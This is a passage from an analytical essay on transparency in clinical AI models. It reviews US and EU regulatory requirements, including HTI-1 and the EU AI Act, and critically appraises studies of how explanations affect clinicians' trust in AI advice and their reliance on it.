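A developer can disclose a great deal about a model in a model card without making the model transparent in any of Lipton's three senses.

Suppose two companies sell software that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care. The first publishes everything about its neural network, including the code, the training records, the validation results and all 50,000 weights. Any researcher can reproduce its predictions, but nobody can say what most of the weights mean. The second company sells the six-item point score from the earlier example, but it treats the items as a trade secret and its screen shows only the predicted risk, such as 9%.

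Both products are black boxes to a physician, for different reasons. The second company could print a card with the items and points so that the physician could compute the score by hand, but the first company has nothing left to publish. A disclosure rule therefore helps most when secrecy is the only obstacle. Yet HTI-1 did not list a model's points or weights among the attributes, so the second company could have completed its model card and kept its score secret.

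Disclosure can still reveal problems that a readable model would not. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from a Medicare trial in which software screens requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The decision records were enough to show this, without any knowledge of how the software worked.

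### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. In the 2024 text, section A of that annex includes the regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, and AI software covered by either is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must be assessed this way. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

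The Act does not cover rules written entirely by people, so a point score devised by an expert panel would fall outside it, as under HTI-1. It is less clear whether a simple score learned from data counts as AI.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". A point score would make the output easy to interpret, and an additive model's curves would help, but a provider could argue that a black box with good instructions and an explanation tool is transparent enough.

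Article 14 requires that the system's design enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. This comes closer than any American rule to requiring appropriate reliance. Decomposability would be the most useful form of transparency for noticing anomalies, because an overseer could see that one input had contributed an absurd amount. But Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools, which can include post-hoc explanations.

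Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could often provide this without explaining the model's calculations, for example by saying that software rated a patient as low priority and a nurse agreed because the patient's breathing was normal. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which include triage software but not ordinary medical devices.

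None of these articles requires a training procedure with a single best solution. The closest provision requires keeping technical documentation that records the main design choices and what the system optimises. That documentation is for authorities and assessors, not clinicians.

Medical-device law already requires clinical evidence, risk management and instructions for use for this software, but it does not require that a clinician be able to follow how the software reaches its output. The body that assesses a device will check the AI Act's additional requirements in the same procedure, so developers should not need two approvals. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to section B of Annex I of the Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

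Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the developers of clinical models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under section A of Annex I (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need before the requirements begin (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

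Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so in 2029 a hospital could still be using a black-box system that has never had to meet either article.

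## What clinicians say they trust

The law rarely stops a hospital from buying a black-box model, but the hospital's doctors could still refuse to use it. Developers of interpretable models often cite this possible refusal as the reason for their work. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) made up a typical speech in which a researcher says that doctors will reject a neural network's cancer diagnosis without an explanation. He objected that few people who repeat this claim have asked doctors what they would refuse, what they want instead, and whether any model could provide it, though he did not argue that the claim is false.

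Lipton writes that no technique for interpreting a model trained on past cases can satisfy people who insist that lending software must understand what a loan is. Similarly, a doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high may want to know what is making the patient ill. A point score can show that high-flow oxygen added 2 points, but not what caused the illness. Lipton notes that a linear model is simple but does not explain what its predictions depend on in the world, while nearly the opposite is true of human experts. He also rejects the argument that nobody should ask for explanations of a model's predictions because humans cannot explain their decisions either, since people who make this argument still ask others to explain themselves.

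### Answers from interviews

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared more about how to use and act on a system's output within their existing work than about technical transparency, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. If these eight clinicians are typical, the people who approve a model for the hospital are the ones who most need to read its weights.

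*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Yushu Liu, Chenxi Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to July 2024, most of them based on interviews or similar methods. Health professionals mainly asked for post-hoc explanations of individual cases, such as the relevance of each input, and often named heat maps as a reason to trust a system. They also wanted software that is easy to use and works with their electronic records. The review recommends better post-hoc explanations.

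That recommendation accepts what clinicians say they want without question. A doctor cannot tell from a heat map whether an untrained network would have produced the same one, as happened with Guided Backprop. Clinicians may also ask for heat maps because developers have shown them little else.

Other clinicians put accuracy first. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted the tool to meet the same standards as any other investigation, and asked "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity". Other doctors in the study gained confidence when the tool's output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. This is a weak check, because a tool that matches them on easy X-rays may still get difficult ones wrong. The health professionals in *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* also considered accuracy and reliability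 necessary for trust.

Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, but participants still consistently demanded explanations as a support tool. These answers are compatible, since a doctor may want validation before using a system at all and an explanation when its output conflicts with their own judgment about a patient.

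High ratings of importance are less informative. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a panel of health professionals, software developers, patient representatives and others. Of the 29 who answered the first questionnaire, 25 called AI transparency important or very important, but 13 had never come across the concept, so those 13 were unlikely to be distinguishing simulatability from decomposability. A more useful later result is that panel members required more transparency as the software's role grew from informing a patient to advising on treatment.

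### An admission tool with and without reasons

For *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians a tool to try, whereas interviews record what clinicians expect to want. The tool, CORONET, is a random forest that helps to decide whether a cancer patient with COVID-19 needs a hospital bed. It returns a score from 0 to 3. A score below 1 means discharge, above 1 means admission, and above 2.3 indicates a risk of severe illness.

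The explanation consisted of two charts. One placed the patient among all the patients used to build the model, coloured by outcome, so a viewer could see that some earlier recommendations had been wrong. The other was a bar chart of SHAP values, which showed how much each input had moved the score towards admission or discharge.

The 23 participants included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Each made decisions about five invented patients using only the score and recommendation, then answered questions about the tool. They then made decisions about five more patients with the charts added, and answered the same questions again. Before starting, 20 participants said they wanted to know which inputs contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. They cared significantly less about the mathematics behind the model.

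The charts divided them, as the changes in their answers show.

| Question about the tool | More positive with charts | Less positive with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the output | 34% | 23% |
| Help in making safe decisions | 26% | 26% |
| Reassurance about a decision | 22% | 35% |
| Understanding when and why the tool is wrong | 26% | 17% |
| Help when unsure what to do | 52% | 22% |

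Wysocki and colleagues found that the charts did not significantly change trust, satisfaction or understanding. The result for help when unsure came closest to significance (p = 0.056). The charts also made no difference to whether participants would use CORONET in practice. Although 18 of the 23 participants found the bar chart easy to interpret, it did not significantly improve their understanding of the tool's failures.

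The two cases that CORONET got wrong suggest why. Both patients needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, which had damaged one patient's kidneys, but CORONET recommended discharge because it assesses only the severity of COVID-19. Many participants followed its recommendation. The charts could not show a danger that the model did not account for, and neither could a point score with the same inputs. A sentence stating that the tool does not account for complications of chemotherapy would probably have helped more than either chart.

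The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on trust in either direction. Participants always saw the charts second, and with different patients, so practice or boredom could have hidden a change. Nine participants finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, and spent less than six of those minutes on the ten patients.

Wysocki and colleagues state that CORONET's output is not simulatable, because the forest has more than 100 trees and no user could work out how it reaches a score. They call the output modular because each bar in the chart can be read separately. The forest itself is not modular, since the effect of one input can depend on the others. The study therefore tested whether post-hoc explanations earn trust, and cannot show how the same people would have responded to a model they could compute themselves.

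### How wording can raise trust

A much larger study reached a more favourable result for explanations. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to evaluate 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. The scenarios varied eight features. Three concerned outcomes: the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five concerned process: a familiar interface, explainability, consensus in the team, supervision and personalisation.

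In the statistical model of the trust ratings, explainability had a coefficient of 0.63 and stated accuracy only 0.10. Familiarity (0.71) and team consensus (0.64) mattered at least as much as explainability. Ríos-Díaz concludes that clinicians seem to treat AI systems as agents that need social validation as well as technical checks. The average process feature had about 2.4 times the effect of the average outcome feature. The five process features together accounted for 80.3% of the combined size of the effects, but that share overstates the difference because they would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight features had mattered equally.

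The size of a coefficient in a vignette study depends on how far apart the researcher sets the two versions of a scenario, so wording can produce a gap like the one between explainability and accuracy. Suppose one version says that the system "explains its reasoning clearly" and the other says that it "gives no reasons". These are opposite extremes, and readers of the first version don't get to judge for themselves whether the explanation is clear. Suppose the versions for accuracy say "94% accurate" and "88% accurate". Both figures sound good, and they differ by only six percentage points. If those six points raise trust by 0.10 and the effect is proportional, then comparing 94% with 55% would raise it by 0.65, about as much as explainability did.

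An accuracy percentage is also hard to use on its own. If 5% of patients have a disease, software that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. A careful doctor therefore has good reason to give little weight to "94% accurate" in a vignette and a great deal to a proper validation study. This would reconcile the Spanish ratings with the interviews, in which clinicians put validation first. Alternatively, clinicians may not know what sways them and may name accuracy because it is the respectable answer. Ratings of imagined systems cannot show which explanation is right.

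Other researchers who use vignettes have acknowledged the problem. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which reports two experiments on patients' trust, cautions that the specific wording of its vignettes could have lowered the ratings overall and that general phrases may have left readers unsure what the AI had contributed.

A third vignette study, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, found no sign that trust rises with explainability. It divided 68 clinicians among three scenarios. They rated explainability lower for a triage system (3.92) than for the other two systems (4.47 and 4.54), but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it is weak evidence against the Spanish result.

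### Preferences from small surveys

Many claims about clinicians' trust rest on even less evidence. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) built a model of risk in pregnancy and showed three cases to 14 health professionals in Bangladesh. For each case, the participants chose between three displays: a "hybrid" with readable rules, SHAP values and the patient's clinical measurements; one with SHAP values but no rules; and one with little more than a risk score. They chose the hybrid 30 times out of 42. Yesmin and colleagues conclude that combining rules with SHAP improves trust.

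The hybrid also showed the most information, so participants may have preferred it for reasons unrelated to its rules. The 42 choices came from only 14 people, all with less than five years' experience. In the high-risk case, where a mistake would do the most harm, 8 participants chose the hybrid and 6 chose SHAP alone. In 23 of 42 answers, participants said they would trust the explanations in clinical practice, but the published figures do not separate these answers by display, so they cannot show whether the hybrid earned more trust than the others. The average clarity rating was about 3 out of 5, though it is unclear whether the ratings refer to the hybrid.

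The rules did not make the model transparent either, because they only produced a risk score that became one of eight inputs to a boosted ensemble. A clinician who read all 12 rules would still not know how the ensemble combined that score with the other seven inputs. According to SHAP, the most important input was access to health care, which Yesmin and colleagues had added to the data as synthetic regional scores. The participants wanted obstetric history and the length of the pregnancy, which were missing. When asked what would hinder adoption, half of the 14 participants named internet connections and only two named trust.

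Some surveys ask about AI without showing respondents a working system with explanations. One such survey, *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026), reports a correlation of 0.48 between knowledge of explainable AI and belief in AI-aided choices. People who already like AI may read more about it, which would produce the same correlation even if explanations had no effect on trust.

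Studies ask about trust in widely varying ways. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists examples. Some questions are neutral, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" Another asks for agreement with the statement "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Participants can easily agree with that statement out of politeness, and the study will then report that explanations increase trust. Asking the neutral question of two groups, only one of which sees explanations, would avoid this problem.

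### How often explanations raised trust

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 articles, and found ten studies that had measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust.

| Reported effect of explanations on trust | Studies |
|---|---|
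| Increased | 5 |
| Increased or decreased, depending on the explanation | 2 |
| No effect, or no clear conclusion | 3 |

Half of the studies reported an increase, and none reported a straightforward decrease. But this count gives the studies equal weight, although their evidence varies greatly in strength. One of the five positive studies had ten physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. The largest of the five surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who perceived an AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. The finding links two opinions, either of which could have caused the other.

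The studies that found no effect are just as uneven. One had only two physicians, while another was an experiment in which 223 doctors read X-rays with or without annotations marking the basis of the advice. The annotations had little or no effect on the doctors' trust in the advice or confidence in their own diagnosis. This experiment is the review's best evidence that a visual explanation can leave trust unchanged. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

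The two studies with mixed results, both about prescribing for cancer, are the most informative about why explanations fail. Some clinicians skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or slow to read. Others misread them, or consulted them only to confirm what they had already decided. Using an explanation only for confirmation may raise a clinician's trust for a bad reason. In interviews, several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because understanding some decisions took so much effort.

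None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been right, so they can't show whether an increase in trust was an improvement. In a newer study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians gave a system an average trust rating of 5.18 out of 7. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly with the system, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The researchers consider it a benefit that clinicians could "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy" by checking its logic against medical knowledge, but this is a benefit only if the system displays the logic the model used.

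### Transparent models and added explanations

None of these studies shows whether clinicians trust a transparent model more than a black box. Wysocki and colleagues added charts to a random forest. All ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review offered explanations that could be added to a prediction. The survey in Bangladesh compared displays, and the Spanish study varied the descriptions of imaginary systems. The 16 specialists rated only one system, which its developers call interpretable.

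The apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to testing the model itself, because its lay participants saw mostly the same predictions whichever model they were given. Seeing a small model's weights made them only slightly more confident in it, and the effect did not recur. A similar test with neurologists could show one group the items and points of 2HELPS2B and another group the same risks from a black box with SHAP values. Since both groups would see the same predictions, any difference in trust would have to come from the model's transparency or from how the two displays looked.

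Doctors' own knowledge might matter more to their trust than the type of model. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes an experiment in which doctors and students judged models by explanations that varied in how faithful they were to the model and how well they agreed with medical knowledge. Participants were shown a score for faithfulness. The doctors based their trust on agreement with medical knowledge. The students tended to go by the faithfulness score, though not every comparison was statistically significant. One student said they used the score for lung images because they did not know whether the highlighted area was correct.

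A doctor who judges this way would distrust the additive pneumonia model after seeing that it treats asthma as lowering the risk of death, and would be right to distrust it for deciding whom to admit. The same doctor might trust a black box that had learned the same pattern if its explanation listed age, breathing rate and urea but not asthma.

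## How transparency changes clinicians' decisions

Patients benefit from a model only if clinicians follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers can measure both in an experiment if they know which advice is wrong, but a single accuracy figure combines the two. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and clinicians follow 70% of both its correct and its wrong advice. They reach the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases. If an explanation persuades them to follow 80% of both, their accuracy rises to 74%, even though they accept more wrong advice.

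### Explanations beside wrong advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a machine-learning model. In eight of the 12, the top recommendation was a drug that five experts considered the best choice, and in the other four it was a poor choice. The researchers scored each clinician's choice as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), using the experts' ratings.

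Each recommendation came with one of three explanations or none. The placebo explanation was only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Another listed four features of the patient's history, and the third gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without any advice.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
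|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Only the score of 0.262 differed significantly from the score without advice. It did not differ significantly from the score of 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation, so the experiment is stronger evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that explanations made their decisions worse.

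The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Someone who always chose the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, the same as without it. This may be partly because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn that the advice was usually right. Clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning followed the advice in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning.

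*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They diagnosed two cases unaided, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray.

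Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model's two results was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps may have prevented much of the harm or none of it.

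One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in these patients. Many clinicians still accepted the diagnosis despite this clue to the fault. Jabbour comments in the article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, which is difficult when it is only a coloured patch over a bone.

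### Marked regions on chest X-rays

Simple markings can make correct advice easier to follow. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians in the United States and Canada reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows pointed to the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. Internists and emergency physicians were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with arrows. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they did well without help.

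All of the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. The gain in accuracy was therefore a rise in agreement, and arrows might have raised agreement with wrong advice just as much. A radiologist placed the arrows, so they were probably more precise than a real network's heat map.

A later experiment with 220 US physicians did include wrong advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, much like a prototype. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, which was not a significant difference. They also accepted advice more quickly with boxes, whether or not the advice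 was correct. Since every physician saw some kind of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether plain advice would have misled them less.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports the clearest result in favour of explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, helped by either a black-box system or an explainable one. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images they classified correctly, was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with the explainable system. The confidence interval for the gain was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

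Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The arithmetic implies that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy images with the black box and 77% with explanations. If the system had raised many of those false alarms, the explanations helped radiologists reject wrong advice. This contrasts with Jabbour and colleagues' result, and a likely reason is that the tasks differ. A radiologist can judge whether a marked spot is a lesion, but a highlighted patch of bone neither confirms nor rules out pneumonia.

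### Doses with no agreed answer

Clinicians' reliance on a model is harder to judge when experts disagree about the right treatment, as they often do for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The best-known model for choosing sepsis treatment is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of similar patients and picks the treatment with the highest estimated chance of survival for that group.

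Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important inputs. The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. The shift in vasopressor prescriptions was also about the same with or without the explanation.

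The explanation therefore had no measurable effect on how much doctors changed their doses. Doctors who rated it as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely either, which is a good reason to doubt surveys that measure the value of explanations by asking people how useful they find them. The experiment cannot show whether the changes would have helped patients, because nobody knows the correct doses.

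*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real records. They had no AI advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart of five alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants rated the advice with the SHAP chart 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale than the recommendation alone, and it gave them more confidence. But the explanations did not appear to change how often they agreed with the AI.

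The SHAP chart showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should receive a particular treatment, which the clinicians most needed to check. The fixed order is another weakness, because practice with the system could also have raised the later ratings.

In the recordings, clinicians used the advice in four ways. Some ignored it throughout, and some relied on at least part of it in every decision. Others considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, accepting, changing or postponing separate parts. For example, the AI recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids for a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure. Most senior physicians who saw her case without the AI preferred more fluids and no change in vasopressor. A clinician could compromise by increasing both, but the model's estimate for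 its recommended combination would not apply to that treatment, and a simple count of agreement would not capture such a decision.

Researchers can work around the lack of a right answer by including plainly dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation in which doctors saw both safe and unsafe recommendations for sepsis cases. They changed their prescriptions after seeing the advice in 105 of 228 trials. Doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

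### Ignoring good advice

Most of these experiments were designed to find over-reliance, but more recent work has drawn attention to under-reliance. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports an experiment in which radiologists and less experienced readers from ten countries examined 50 head CT cases. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the published version, with 50 radiologists and 75 novices. Participants looked for bleeding with no AI, with plain AI advice, and with advice that included markings on the scan. The advice was correct in 80% of cases.

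Rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice did, partly because readers had more chances to do it. The advice was correct in 40 of the 50 cases and wrong in ten. A reader who rejected a fifth of the correct advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would therefore make eight errors by rejecting advice and five by accepting it. With a less accurate model, accepting wrong advice could easily lower performance more.

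Correct advice with markings raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with reading unaided. This comparison does not separate the effect of the markings from that of the advice, but readers rated marked advice as slightly more useful than plain advice.

Other studies that separate the two effects have found little gain from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in experiments that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 did best when they saw only the prediction. People also relied on the AI more if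 they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared a copilot for kidney specialists and obstetricians with no AI at all. Each of the 16 participants assessed five patients with the copilot and five with an ordinary summary of the records. The accuracy figures come from eight participants, all at one kidney department, who made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with the copilot (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5%). The difference was not significant.

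Senior staff improved from 14 to 20 correct assessments out of 25, while junior staff fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. Neither change was significant. The model was right about eight of the ten patients, so the junior clinicians would have done better by following it every time. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but the accuracy figures combine these with the cases it got right, so they do not separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

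Participants reported a lower mental workload with the copilot, though their time per case was about the same, at 118 seconds with it and 113 without. The system showed a graph of risk over time, a list of important inputs and written advice from a language model, and any of these could have reduced the effort. Its predictions came from a neural network with thousands of weights, so the study did not test a model that a clinician could compute by hand or understand part by part.

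### Prototypes and a point score

Studies of prototype networks come closer to testing transparency, because these models compare each new case with stored cases as part of their calculation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested one in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asking ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days without help to 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions. Showing them the prototypes as well reduced the error only slightly further, and the effect varied between individuals.

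Barnett and colleagues tested a prototype network for reading EEGs in a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*. The network sorts short recordings into six patterns, such as discharges on one side of the brain and seizures, and displays similar recordings from earlier patients. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the network, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% when they used it. The study had no black-box arm, in which readers would have seen only the network's answer, so they might have improved just as much without the similar recordings.

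In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants used both a standard clinical prediction rule, which is a point score, and an AI system. They detected 10% of strep infections with the rule and 60% to 62% with the AI, depending on whether they saw the AI's performance figures, the contribution of each input, or similar examples. The rule and the AI made different predictions, so the gap may have nothing to do with transparency. The three displays produced similar results, which suggests that the AI's advice mattered far more than the information shown with it.

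### Shorter EEG recordings in Texas

The seizure score 2HELPS2B has the form of transparency that these systems lack. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured what happened after three sites of the University of Texas Medical Branch began including it in routine reports in January 2025. The specialists who read the EEGs added a standard text to their first report, giving the score, the risk of a seizure and the recommended length of monitoring. The treating team then decided when to stop monitoring.

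Valaparla and colleagues compared low-risk patients (a score of 2 or less) from the two months before the change with those from the four months after it.

| Score | Recommended | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours (14 patients) | 16.4 hours (16 patients) |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours (22 patients) | 22.0 hours (47 patients) |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours (9 patients) | 26.0 hours (38 patients) |

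They report that monitoring fell by about 22.5%, short of their 30% target. That figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February, the highest and lowest monthly averages. Across all the low-risk patients in the table, the average fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. The 15% figure understates the change because more of the later patients had a score of 2 and needed longer monitoring. With the earlier mix of scores, the fall would have been about 21%.

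Staff still monitored patients with a score of 0 for more than 15 hours longer than recommended. This may partly reflect other uses of EEG rather than under-reliance on a simple and well-validated score. After a cardiac arrest, doctors also use EEG to judge how well the brain may recover, and the seizure score does not estimate how much monitoring that requires. Valaparla and colleagues found that most low-risk patients with more than 24 hours of monitoring were in intensive care with brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Teams also tended to continue monitoring patients who were heavily sedated or had received large doses of anti-seizure drugs, which can change the EEG. Overruling the score may be the right decision for such patients.

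These reasons probably do not explain all of the extra hours. Cardiac arrest was the main reason for monitoring in only about 7 of the 101 later patients. Logistics may also have added to the hours. For instance, if a specialist does not write the first report until the next morning, nobody can follow its advice to stop monitoring after one hour.

The study had no control group, so the score may not have caused all of the reduction. The specialists received teaching and regular reminders at the same time, which could have shortened recordings by drawing attention to their length. Two months is also a short period for measuring earlier practice. A group of similar hospitals that gave the same teaching without the score would have helped separate these effects.

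None of the low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, although roughly 15 of the 101 would have been expected to, based on the risks that Struck and colleagues measured in their validation. The Texas patients may have been less ill, since many were on general wards. Readers who already knew about a seizure may also have given the first hour a higher score. After monitoring ended, the researchers could detect only seizures with visible signs. The result is reassuring but does not prove that the shorter recordings were safe.

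Even a well-controlled version of this study would not show whether transparency affected staff decisions. Staff could have responded to the score because they understood its items, or because the report's plain wording made it clear when to stop, in which case a black box that printed "12 hours" might have had the same effect.

### Why explanations often fail to prevent errors

Developers mostly hope that clinicians will check an explanation against their medical knowledge. In the copilot study, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to test the model's logic. Only three junior clinicians supplied recordings, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general claim about experience.

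Checking an explanation against medical knowledge can also mislead clinicians. Some doctors in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues commented that the inputs listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. That was a good reason to reject the model's advice if the model was wrong, but if it had found a real pattern unknown to medicine, the same check would have led them to reject correct advice. A plausible explanation can likewise lead clinicians to accept a wrong prediction.

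The mere presence of an explanation may also reassure people. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations increased the influence of advice, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. The placebo explanation used by Jacobs and colleagues tested this idea in clinicians and gave it little support. Clinicians scored slightly lower with the placebo than with no explanation when the advice was correct, and slightly higher when it was wrong. Reassurance should have had the opposite effect.

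Long or detailed explanations can overload readers. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), the most in-depth type of explanation earned the most trust in interviews but increased mental effort. Another type let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but it did not help them assess how the system had reached the overall cancer stage. Several users of the copilot called its risk graph messy or overwhelming when it displayed many measurements at once. In the large experiment with lay people by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, visible weights similarly seemed to distract participants from an unusual apartment.

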